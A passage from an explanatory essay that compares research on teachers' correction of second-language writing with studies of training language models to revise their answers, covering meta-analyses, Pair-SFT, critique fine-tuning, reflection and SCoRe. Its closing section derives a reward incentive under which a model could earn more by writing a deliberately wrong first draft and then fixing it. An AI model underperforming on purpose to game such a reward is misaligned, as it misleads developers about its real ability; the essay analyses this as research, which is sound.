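A *d* of 1 means the corrected group did one standard deviation better. For second-language research, Plonsky and Oswald proposed treating 0.40 as a small effect, 0.70 as medium and 1.00 as large. In 2015, Plonsky and Brown counted 18 meta-analyses of error correction, whose average effects ranged from −0.155, a very slight harm, to 1.16, a large benefit.

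The lowest figure was Truscott's own, from 2007. In *The Effectiveness of Error Correction*, Truscott attributes the spread to the different questions reviewers ask. He argues that what matters to a teacher is whether correction improves learners' ability to use the language in practice, to express their ideas and feelings. Many reviewers ask only whether correction has "effects", so they average studies that measured quite different things. Some studies tested learners on grammar exercises, and a few assessed only their revisions of the corrected text.

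Russell and Spada's review, which produced the 1.16 figure, is the main example. It included three studies of revision alone, with effects of 1.98, 1.25 and 2.18. It recorded the effect in a study by Fazio as +0.74, but the corrected group had done worse, so the figure should have been −0.74. It also left out three relevant studies with effects near or below zero. If we treat the published figure as a simple average over 15 studies, we can estimate roughly how much these decisions contributed.

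| Change to the review | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| As published | 1.16 |
| Remove the three revision studies | 1.00 |
| Correct the sign of Fazio's result | 0.88 |
| Add the three omitted studies | 0.66 |

The repairs reduce the effect from large to small, but not to near zero. The effect comes close to zero only if a reviewer also discards the studies with artificial tasks, as Truscott did in 2007. That left five studies comparing corrected with uncorrected students. Their average effect was −0.155, which is too close to zero to give much support to the suggestion that correction may do harm.

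*The Efficacy of Written Corrective Feedback in Improving L2 Written Accuracy* (Kang and Han, 2015) combined 21 studies and found an overall effect size of 0.54. Truscott points out that the effect in their data was smaller when learners received more correction and when it went on longer. The same pattern appears in Shaofeng Li's 2010 review of spoken correction. This is awkward for people who recommend correction, since more of it should help more if it teaches accurate writing, but the pattern comes from comparing different studies. Short studies tended to use narrow exercises and tests that matched them, while long ones tended to use ordinary courses and free writing. Truscott also gives this explanation, which attributes the pattern more to the tests than to the amount of correction.

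Truscott (2007) favours studies that compare correction with alternatives teachers use, such as comments on content, and criticises reviewers who exclude them. That is the right comparison for a teacher choosing what feedback to give, but it can't isolate what correction teaches, because comments on content may also improve a student's grammar. In Sheppard's study, both groups became significantly more accurate with verb forms. When two groups improve equally, comparing them can't show whether both kinds of feedback helped or neither did.

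Van Beuningen (2010), in *Corrective Feedback in L2 Writing*, argues from the controlled studies that the gains are real and can last, in one case for ten months, which is hard to reconcile with pseudolearning. Meng counts gains in new texts in ten of eleven recent experiments, all except Truscott and Hsu's. However, most of the ten concern the same two uses of English articles, so the count overstates how widely the finding applies.

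The 2012 Dutch experiment carries more weight than the count of studies. It used free writing, corrected all errors and had proper controls, so it nearly meets Truscott's standard, but his review does not discuss it. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since Van Beuningen ran the Dutch experiments and Truscott acknowledges that he writes to show that correction fails. The evidence suggests that correction can modestly improve later writing, but how much learners improve a draft after correction is a poor guide to whether their later writing improves.

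### Concepts that separate learning from its appearance

What Truscott and Hsu observed fits a distinction psychologists draw between performance and learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as what someone can do during practice or just after it, and learning as a relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations. The evidence comes from many tasks besides writing. Rohrer and Taylor (2007), for example, had college students practise finding the volumes of unusual solids. Students who practised one kind of solid at a time got 89% of the practice problems right, against 60% for those who practised the kinds mixed together. A week later, the first group scored 20% and the second 63%.

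Learners can also learn something without their scores improving during practice. Rats that explore a maze without a reward show little sign of learning it, but once food is introduced, they soon run it as well as rats that have had food all along.

*Analyzing Revision* (Faigley and Witte, 1981) separated surface changes, such as correcting spelling or substituting a synonym, from changes to meaning, and counted a change to meaning as major if it would alter a summary of the text. The study compared six inexperienced students, six advanced students and six expert adult writers. The inexperienced students mostly made surface changes, while the other two groups changed meaning more often. The experts varied widely, so the number of changes is not a measure of skill. Most of the experiments in the dispute over correction concerned grammar and spelling, so they show little about whether feedback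 teaches learners to revise meaning. A learner might pick up nothing about using articles from a marked essay and still learn to rethink an argument, or the reverse.

Uptake is what a learner does with feedback after receiving it. It is easy to observe and can be high. Meng reports that the 50 Japanese college students in Ashwell's study acted on three quarters of the comments about form when they revised. Some uptake is probably necessary for learning, since feedback that a learner ignores can hardly teach much, but Truscott and Hsu's result shows that it is not enough. Miller and Pan, who reviewed studies in which teachers repeated a learner's sentence in corrected form, acknowledged that the gains they found might be only an immediate response to the correction.

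In *The development of student feedback literacy* (2018), Carless and Boud shifted attention from the comment to the student. They define feedback literacy as the understanding, capacity and disposition a student needs to make sense of comments and use them. It has four parts: appreciating what feedback is for, judging the quality of work, managing the emotions that criticism provokes, and taking action. They suggest that students develop it by commenting on one another's work and analysing examples. The paper is a proposal built on earlier research, and it does not test whether students with more feedback literacy produce better work. The ability to judge quality is the nearest thing in education research to a disposition to reconsider, because it gives a student some basis for rejecting a bad comment.

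Torrance (2007), in *Assessment as learning?*, described the opposite danger. The research examined colleges, workplaces and adult education in England, where tutors published detailed criteria, coached students to meet them and commented on drafts until the work passed. More students succeeded, but Torrance argued that "criteria compliance" was coming to replace learning. Case studies and interviews can show that students and tutors worked this way, but not how much the students would have known without the coaching. Torrance's compliance also differs from Kelman's, which lasts only while someone is watching, because students can follow published criteria in private.

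### What helps feedback carry over

Whether learners gain from revising depends most clearly on the information in the feedback. Underlining a word doesn't supply the correct form, so a learner who fixes it could already produce that form. This would explain why underlining helped Truscott and Hsu's students to revise but produced no measurable learning, and why direct correction did more for grammar in the Dutch experiment. An earlier Dutch study with 62 pupils found a similar pattern. Direct correction and error codes both improved revisions, but only the group with direct correction did significantly better than the controls in a new text. The difference between the two corrected groups was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

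There is a reasonable case that pupils learn more from indirect correction, which marks an error but leaves them to fix it. Working out a correction takes more thought than copying one, so pupils should remember it better. The Dutch results support this for spelling and punctuation, where Van Beuningen reports that improvement lasted longest after indirect correction. Perhaps pupils can look up or recall a spelling once they know it is wrong, but have to guess how to fix a faulty sentence structure.

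Poorebrahim (2017), in *Indirect Written Corrective Feedback, Revision, and Learning*, studied two classes of Iranian teenagers, one of boys and one of girls, each with its own teacher, and randomly assigned the learners in each class to one of two kinds of feedback. Over four assignments, one group had its errors underlined and the other saw only a cross beside each line that contained an error. When revising, the underlined group removed between 2.4 and 2.8 errors per 100 words, and the other group between 0.8 and 1.7. In a new essay at the end, the underlined group made 2.8 errors per 100 words and the other 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had improved by similar amounts since the start of the term. The study had seven students in each group and no group without feedback, so it can't establish what caused the improvement. It again shows that more explicit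 marks can produce much better revisions without a matching advantage in later writing.

Learners seem to keep the gains from feedback longer when it includes an explanation. In a study of 63 advanced learners by Bitchener and Knoch, circling errors and explaining the rule both improved the use of articles at first, but after ten weeks only the learners who had received an explanation kept their gains. Sheen found that correction with and without explanation worked equally well in an immediate test, but that learners who had received explanations did better in a later one. Two other studies by Bitchener and Knoch found no difference between the methods at any point, so the benefit is not reliable. Sheen also found that learners with a stronger aptitude for analysing language gained more from correction, which suggests that some of them work out the rule for themselves.

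The effect of correction also depends on the kind of error. Bitchener, Young and Cameron found that correction together with a short individual meeting improved learners' use of the past tense and the definite article but not prepositions, which follow few general rules in English. Their evidence is weak because the group that did best also received 20 hours of teaching a week, while the other groups received ten and four. Poorebrahim also saw the least improvement in prepositions. A correction that illustrates a rule can help learners with other phrases, while one that settles a single phrase helps only when that phrase comes up again.

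Correcting fewer kinds of error may make each correction easier to absorb. Sheen, Wright and Moldawa found that learners corrected only on articles improved more than learners corrected on five features, even on the features where the first group had received no correction. But the broader correction was unsystematic, marking some errors and leaving others unmarked. Ellis and colleagues found no difference between narrow and broad correction, and the Dutch pupils benefited from having all their errors corrected.

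Finally, learners may need to act on feedback to learn from it. In a study by Chandler, 15 students had to correct the errors their teacher marked, while 16 received marks without having to revise. Ten weeks later, the students who revised were making significantly fewer errors in new essays, and the others had not improved. The study had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether correction is better than no correction. It offers some evidence on whether revising adds to the benefit of receiving feedback, but the comparison is imperfect because the students who revised also received a second set of corrections on their revised drafts.

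### How far the comparison with models goes

The distinction between revising well and doing better later is the part of this research that applies most directly to models. A critique may account for the improvement in a model's second answers, as the underlining did for the students in Taiwan. To find out what a model learned from training on revision records, researchers must therefore test it on new tasks without a critique.

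Finding an error and fixing it are separate skills in people too. In a 1997 study, Icy Lee planted errors in a newspaper article and asked learners to find and correct them. Learners who saw the errors underlined corrected far more than learners who were told only which lines contained errors or were told nothing. Finding the errors was evidently harder than fixing them. DeepSeek's proof-writing model could similarly repair faults that a verifier listed, but it marked its own flawed proofs as correct.

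The writing experiments didn't test whether learners became more inclined to check their drafts or whether they would reject wrong corrections, and both questions matter a great deal for models. The experiments measured the accuracy of the next first draft, which could improve without learners checking their work any more than before. Learners who had become better at checking might also still write careless first drafts. To find out whether learners had become more inclined to reconsider, the experimenters would have had to let everyone revise the new text unaided and then score the changes. The feedback was also meant to be right. Nobody deliberately underlined correct sentences to see whether students would spoil them, so the results don't show whether students judged the corrections or simply accepted them all.

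The comparison between pupils and language models fails most clearly on when learning happens. Revising an essay may change the pupil. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and in ordinary use these stay fixed throughout a conversation. The model can use a correction, even on a later question, as long as the correction remains in the text it is processing, much as a pupil can consult a marked essay on the desk. A new conversation starts from the same weights. Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next, but this adds to the text the model processes without changing its weights.

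Truscott and Hsu's third week therefore corresponds to two different tests of a model. If nobody has trained the model in between, it will show no carry-over to a new task in a new conversation, however well it revises. The informative test is to give it the new task after developers have trained it on the revision records and changed its weights.

That training also differs from teaching. Many researchers hold that learners must notice a correction before they can learn from it, and a bored or anxious pupil may not. Supervised fine-tuning requires no attention or goodwill. It adjusts the weights to make the target text more likely, whatever that text is, so what a model learns depends heavily on the developers' choice of target, much as what a pupil learns depends on engagement. The Dutch pupils who simply wrote another text have no exact counterpart, because a person can practise without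 being told anything, while a model's weights change only if training supplies a text to imitate or a score to raise.

Teachers test again after several weeks because people forget. A model's weights do not change on their own over time, but further training can overwrite what earlier training put there, so the equivalent of a delayed test is one that follows more training on other material. Models are also easier to compare than groups of pupils, which are never quite alike. Much of the argument over correction concerns differences between those groups, such as the hours of teaching they received. A developer can train one copy of a model on revisions with the feedback and an identical copy on the same revisions without it, then attribute any consistent difference between them to the feedback.

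## Imitating finished revisions

Supervised fine-tuning on revision records raises the probability of the revised attempt, given whatever comes before it in the record. When the record contains no feedback, training maximises

log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) = Σ log p(next token of *y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁, the tokens of *y*₂ so far)

Every token of the revision enters this sum, including those that repeat the draft. In the addition example, the first attempt was 1505629 and the revision 1405629, so a model that copied the draft would get six of the seven digits right. Revised proofs and programs also often share most of their lines with the draft. Copying is easy to learn and reproduces most of the target, but the few tokens that correct the error are hard to predict without finding it.

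The objective also takes as given a draft, *y*₁, that the developers set before training began, but in use the model has to revise whatever it has just written. So even if every revision in the records is correct, training on them may teach a model to copy drafts or to repair errors it doesn't make.

### Training on pairs of attempts

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found both problems in Gemini 1.5 Flash, a long-outdated Google model. The model solved 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The researchers then told it that there might be an error in its solution and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the answer. They used the same message after right and wrong answers, so this was self-correction without outside feedback, although the wording hints at an error. Before any further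 training, revising lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

The researchers then fine-tuned it on records made from its own answers, using two methods. STaR kept only exchanges in which the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and went through three rounds of collecting and training. Pair-SFT, adapted from the corrector of Welleck and colleagues, paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, whether or not the model had ever moved from one to the other. Each method also had a version with added pairs in which both answers were right. The table shows correction and abandonment rates calculated from the published results, which give changed answers as shares of all problems.

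| Training data | First attempt | Second attempt | *c* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| The model's successful repairs (STaR) | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong-right pairs (Pair-SFT) | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Pair-SFT raised second-attempt accuracy by almost 13 points, mostly by teaching the model to leave right answers alone. Out of 500 problems, the model corrected 27 wrong answers, up from 23 before training, and changed 18 right answers to wrong ones, down from 79. The first version of STaR was trained without any examples in which a right answer was kept, and it spoiled even more right answers than the untrained model did. Adding pairs in which both attempts were right fixed this but halved the correction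 rate.

In the last row, no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A model can produce this result without evaluating any draft. Suppose 60% of the records pair two right answers and the model can't distinguish right drafts from wrong ones. Its best option is to assign a probability of about 60% to keeping the draft's answer. In this test the model always wrote its most probable next token, so it would keep every answer. This behaviour collapse is easy to miss because the collapsed model had the highest final accuracy in the table.

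Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the text changed between the two attempts. They divided the edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other) by the combined length of both. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the fine-tuned models made small edits and often none. The amount of editing by the Pair-SFT model also differed between new problems and its training problems, which suggests that what it had learned about editing didn't carry over even to problems of the same kind. As with the surface changes that education researchers counted, the size of an edit doesn't show whether it matters, since changing one digit can change the answer.

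### Other people's mistakes and one's own

The Pair-SFT drafts came from Gemini before fine-tuning, which then changed the mistakes the model made. To see whether this mattered, the researchers tested the model during training on a fixed set of drafts from the original model and on fresh drafts it had just written. It got better at correcting the fixed drafts, with a slight improvement even on new problems, but substantially worse at correcting its own. Fine-tuning had taught it to correct the original model's mistakes, which differed from the ones it now made.

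The same thing happened with code. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, another Google model, up from 47.3% before training. When it revised its own programs on a different benchmark, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the untrained model's had risen from 53.7% to 56.7%. This comparison is weaker because every PaLM 2 program was wrong, so the model never had to decide whether to leave one alone, and those tasks resembled the ones in its training. But poor decisions about when to revise don't fully explain the drop, because the trained model also repaired a smaller share of its own wrong programs, 9.8% against 17.1% for the untrained model.

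The drafts in the records may have contained the wrong kinds of error. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using four-digit multiplication, small Sudoku puzzles and three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their approach came from work on self-driving cars. A car trained only on good driving drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because its training included no examples of getting back. Its engineers randomly shifted the camera view during training and trained the car to steer back to the centre.

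For language models, the researchers planted one to four errors in each of a fifth of the worked solutions. They followed each error with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models on those words and the correct step but not on the error itself. To test a model, they cut a solution off just after its first error and let the model continue. Some of these errors were planted, and others came from a twin model trained only on clean solutions, as a substitute for the tested model's own errors.

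| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The planted errors were realistic. When the researchers generated 10,000 of them at each point where a twin had made a mistake in multiplication, they included the twin's exact error at least 95% of the time. The models had been exposed to the right errors but still missed them when they arose naturally.

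A likely reason is that a planted error is usually a line that the model wouldn't have written, so the model can detect it by its low probability. This method fails on the model's own mistakes, which are the lines it rates most probable. The view from an off-centre car is the same however the car got there, but a model that has just added wrongly still has the faulty procedure and may well repeat the error. This account fits Wu and colleagues' results, in which models that acknowledged a mistake but failed to fix it almost always wrote the same wrong step again.

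Whole-problem accuracy rose by less than five points in multiplication. In Sudoku it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third. The models were small and the tasks were toy problems. The researchers also did not count false alarms, so the recognition rates don't measure selectivity.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples in which an answer starts off-topic, breaks off with words such as "wait, that's not right", and begins again. They then altered the model's internal activity as it wrote, which pushed its answers towards an unrelated topic. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The disturbance continued during the second try, which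 may have limited its quality. They describe the experiment as a test of a single training recipe, not a general verdict on fine-tuning.

If the mismatch between drafts were the only problem, training on records built from a model's own errors should solve it. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) tested this in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger model marked an error in each wrong solution and wrote an instruction for fixing it. A frozen copy of the Qwen3 model, which could also see a worked solution, then continued from the error, and Qiu and Agarwal kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They fine-tuned the models on these continuations for 25%, 50% or 100% of the training steps. Any remaining steps used the study's standard method, in which the frozen copy supplies token-by-token targets.

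Models trained on more corrections were better at predicting corrections to problems they hadn't seen. But all the correction-trained versions were worse at recovering from an error than the version trained with the standard method throughout. Training only on corrections also lowered average accuracy on five competition benchmarks, by 7.25 points for the smaller model and 2.42 for the larger, compared with no training. The recovery result is weak evidence, because it comes from 25 held-out questions for one model and 20 for the other, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them. Still, it shows that a model can assign high probability to a good correction without producing one when it writes freely.

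Another test by Qiu and Agarwal suggests why successful repairs may be poor teaching material. With a worked solution in view, Qwen3 models continued correctly after an error in 74.5% to 88.5% of attempts. But when asked whether a partial solution was right so far, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the flawed ones. Evidently the models could reach the right answer by following the worked solution, without finding the error. Records made from such continuations contain a wrong start and a right finish, but no reliable diagnosis for the learner to imitate.

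### What models do after their first answer

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they reply, often state an answer in the working and then keep checking it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, of 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks. Another model marked every line that stated a candidate answer. Human checkers examined 426 of these candidates and accepted 94%. The researchers defined a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

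More than 90% of reflections either repeated the previous answer or followed a right answer with another right one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Kang and colleagues also built a detector that stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated a first answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens but lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, so the text after the first answer had been removing about a fifth of the errors, on balance. A second classifier, which let the model continue longer on some problems, reduced the accuracy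 loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

In their main training experiment, they tested what a model learns from imitating long reflections. They took correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each solution at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model finish from there. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. The set cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 questions, and the set cut at the sixth covered only 3,405 because its solutions were longer.

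Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both did better after training on the longer solutions. Accuracy was on average 4.05 points higher after training on the sixth cut of Qwen3-8B's solutions than on the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3, although the models had learned to write 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution.

However, this experiment couldn't have taught the models much about correction. Every shortened solution ended in the right answer, which implies that all of the first six candidates were right, so the models were imitating repeated confirmation. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on about 6,000 problems. For each problem, they had two solutions by Qwen3-8B, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of problems that used the correcting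 solution from 0% to 100%.

| Share of correcting solutions | Llama: wrong candidate followed by a right one | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: wrong candidate followed by a right one | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Thousands of examples of successful correction made no visible difference. This is the paper's strongest result on imitation, because the amount of correction changed while the problems and the source of the solutions stayed the same. However, the errors came from Qwen3-8B rather than the models being trained, so the mismatch between its drafts and theirs may have contributed to the failure.

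Reinforcement learning on final answers had a similar effect in the two model pairs compared. It raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in a 32-billion-parameter model, while reflection's contribution grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The researchers suggest that solutions with more reflection improve first answers because they show several ways to reach the same result. This is plausible, since the better training set had half as many questions, so its advantage can't have come from wider coverage. But the researchers did not compare varied reflections with repetitive ones, which would test the idea directly.

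### Training on the critique

None of these records trained the learner to explain at any length what was wrong with a draft. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained a model only to write critiques. They took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, with poor-quality answers from the web, and had GPT-4o criticise each answer. Given a question *x* and its answer *y*₁, the model learned to produce the critique *f* by maximising log p(*f* | *x*, *y*₁). GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers correct, so the critiques included approvals as well as objections.

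For comparison, other copies of the same models were trained to imitate either the original answers, answers that GPT-4o had approved, or answers that GPT-4o had written. In the test, every model answered directly, without a critique. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No further training | Best result from imitating answers | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
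| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The greater length of critiques doesn't explain their advantage over answers, because Qwen2.5-Math still reached 55.2% with critiques about as long as ordinary answers. Access to a better teacher doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o also wrote one set of the answers. The critiques didn't have to be very good. A manual check of 50 found faults in roughly 20%, and training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini gave 52.0%. Part of the advantage reflects how little these models gained from imitating answers. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse after imitating GPT-4o's answers than with no further training.

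The study of agents by Zeng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Training on the explanation alone beat training on the corrected action alone by an average of 3.1 points, even when the average leaves out the one small model that gained most in the online store.

The study also shows that good examples can teach the wrong behavior. When the three smaller agents imitated the expert's complete runs in the online store, their success rates fell from between 24.3% and 43.1% to between 15.0% and 19.1%. They kept searching for products until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. The expert itself succeeded 53.1% of the time, and agents that trained on critiques of their own runs reached 58.9% to 65.3%. In customer service, however, imitating the expert worked well, and for two of the three agents it worked slightly better than training on critiques.

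Critiques also gave one agent a better starting point for reinforcement learning in customer service. After 300 steps, it scored about five points higher on new tasks than agents that started from the untrained model or from imitation of the expert. The imitator had earned higher rewards than the untrained model on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new ones.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on 50,000 critiques and found that having it criticise its own work did not improve its accuracy. On MATH, with a little randomness in the choice of tokens, the model scored 78.8% when it answered directly and 77.9% when it criticised each answer and tried again, up to eight times, until it approved one. It missed real errors and rejected correct answers. For example, when asked how many ways there are to pair one of four coloured bowls with one of four coloured glasses, it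 approved a solution that gave 1 and rejected another that gave the correct answer, 16.

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports better results from a similar method. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American math competition, a model trained on its own critiques went from 23.3% on the first attempt to 33.3% on the second. With critiques by DeepSeek-R1 in the training data, it went from 23.3% to 40.0%. Each version replaced only one right answer with a wrong one. These gains are much larger than those from Pair-SFT, and they suggest that training on critiques can improve revision itself. But the two versions corrected only four and six problems, respectively, and a fresh attempt at hard problems would also turn some wrong answers into right ones.

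### Whether better first answers count

Most of the gains from imitation come from better first answers. By Truscott's standard for written correction, this is the desired result, since a student who stops making an error doesn't need to catch it in revision. First answers can also contain corrections, because Kang and colleagues count everything before the first candidate answer as part of the first try, including any errors the model makes and then corrects.

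However, a model can get better at mathematics without becoming more disposed to reconsider answers that may be wrong. In Kang and colleagues' first training experiment, first answers improved even though the reflections contained almost no errors to learn from. Hidden checking before the first answer is unlikely to explain this, because the models used about the same number of tokens to reach that answer whichever set they had trained on. The improvement came from richer worked solutions and had little to do with correction.

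The critique experiments, by contrast, held the questions or the mistakes fixed, and models learned more from an explanation of what was wrong than from a right answer. It is reasonable to say that these models learned from correction. But this did not teach Qwen2.5-Math to correct, since it failed to judge its own answers, and the AIME result is too small to establish that other models learned to.

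The difference matters when someone asks such a model to check its work. If training improves the model's first answers but leaves its correction and abandonment rates unchanged, its accuracy can rise past the break-even point. Asking it to check its answers will then lower its accuracy, although the same request raised it before training.

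## Rewarding improvement between attempts

Reinforcement learning removes one weakness of imitation, because the model revises answers it has just written and so practises on its own current mistakes. But behaviour collapse can still happen. When Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two attempts at each training problem and rewarded only the second, both attempts became more accurate but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to leave most of its answers unchanged.

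Kumar and colleagues explain this by noting that two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. The model can learn to improve its first answer, or it can learn to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. Only the first strategy requires learning to revise, so only it helps when the model's first answer to a new problem is wrong.

In the formula for net change, a higher correction rate adds less as first answers improve, so the reward for learning to revise can become small. If first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rises to 95%, raising the correction rate from zero to 50% adds only 2.5 percentage points. At 100% first-attempt accuracy it adds nothing, and the reward no longer favors a model that can correct errors over one that can't.

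Collapse also brings an immediate reward. Revising lowered the untrained Gemini's score by 11.2 points, so it could have gained that much by copying its first answer. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for a model that writes programs to reproduce charts. The model's revisions made working charts slightly worse on average, so reinforcement learning taught it to repeat its first program.

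### How SCoRe separates the two attempts

Kumar and colleagues' 2024 method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), tries to make revising more rewarding than copying. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rewards for the two attempts, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stage one maximises the average of

*r*₂ − *β*₂ × KL(first attempts)

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for first attempts have moved from those of the original model. Its weight, *β*₂, was 0.1 in mathematics and 0.25 in programming, compared with 0.01 for the ordinary penalty on changes to either attempt. This keeps first answers about as good as they were, so copying them earns no more than the original accuracy, and the model has to write better second attempts to increase its reward.

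Stage two relaxes the restriction on first attempts and rewards both. It also adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

bonus = *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

The bonus is positive when a wrong answer becomes right, negative when a right answer becomes wrong, and zero otherwise. Kumar and colleagues set *α* to 10.

In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* leaves a remainder of 2. It correctly reduced the problem to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and gave the right remainder, 3. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the model often corrected calculations this way, by writing out more steps.

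### What SCoRe changed

The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems and tested it on 500 others. They trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on short Python tasks from MBPP and tested it on the 164 in HumanEval. The correction and abandonment rates (*c* and *k*) are again calculated from the published results.

| Test and model | First attempt | Second attempt | *c* | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
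| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

On MATH, the net change between attempts went from −11.2 points to +4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of those points, 14.4 came from keeping right answers and only 1.2 from additional corrections. The trained model changed only 7 of its 300 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 29 of 200 wrong ones. The rise in the correction rate is small enough to be due to chance, although the errors left after training were probably harder to fix.

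The HumanEval results are better evidence of a gain in correction. The net change improved by 9.2 points, of which 7.3 came from additional corrections. SCoRe repaired 60.6% of the faulty PaLM 2 programs, hardly more than Pair-SFT. But it gained 12.2 points when it revised its own programs, whereas Pair-SFT lost accuracy, so practice on the model's current mistakes evidently mattered.

Still, the 12.2 points may not all come from examining the draft. First attempts on HumanEval did not improve, possibly because the training prompt for first attempts included three worked examples and the test prompt had none. The request for a second attempt was the same in training and testing. The model may therefore have become better at programming but shown it only after that familiar request. Replacing the draft with an unrelated program would have tested this, but the researchers did not report such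 a control.

On MATH, taking the most common answer from 32 independent solutions per problem raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions and revising each one once raised it by 10.5 points. Revising an answer therefore helped more than writing another from scratch, at least for this model.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version, tested on MATH | First attempt | Second attempt | Net change |
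|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Reward for a single attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No stage one | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| Imitation of successful attempts in stage two | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Training on single attempts gave the best first answers, but revising made them worse. Each of the other three versions produced about half the full method's net change. They differed from the full method by only about ten problems out of 500, so the table is better evidence for training on two attempts than for any particular part of SCoRe.

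The gains also level off quickly. If *c* and *k* had stayed at 14.5% and 2.3%, repeated revision would have raised accuracy from 60.0% to about 81% by the tenth attempt. Kumar and colleagues, who had trained the model on only two attempts, found that accuracy rose only slightly after the second attempt and then plateaued.

### When a poor first draft earns more

A bonus for improvement can create a perverse incentive. The table below is derived from SCoRe's formula and is not a published result. It adds the rewards for both attempts to the bonus, with *α* = 2.

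| First answer, then second | *r*₁ + *r*₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, then right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right, then right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right, then wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

A model that could answer correctly on the first attempt can earn a total reward of 3 by writing a wrong draft and then correcting it, but only 2 by being right twice. Correcting a wrong draft earns more for any *α* above 1. With SCoRe's actual value of 10, the totals are 11 and 2.

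SCoRe limits this incentive by reinforcing each attempt only according to its own reward. The first attempt's reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the bonus is not added to it. The same weights produce both attempts, so training the second could still harm the first. But first-attempt accuracy on MATH rose by 7.4 points, with no sign of deliberate mistakes.

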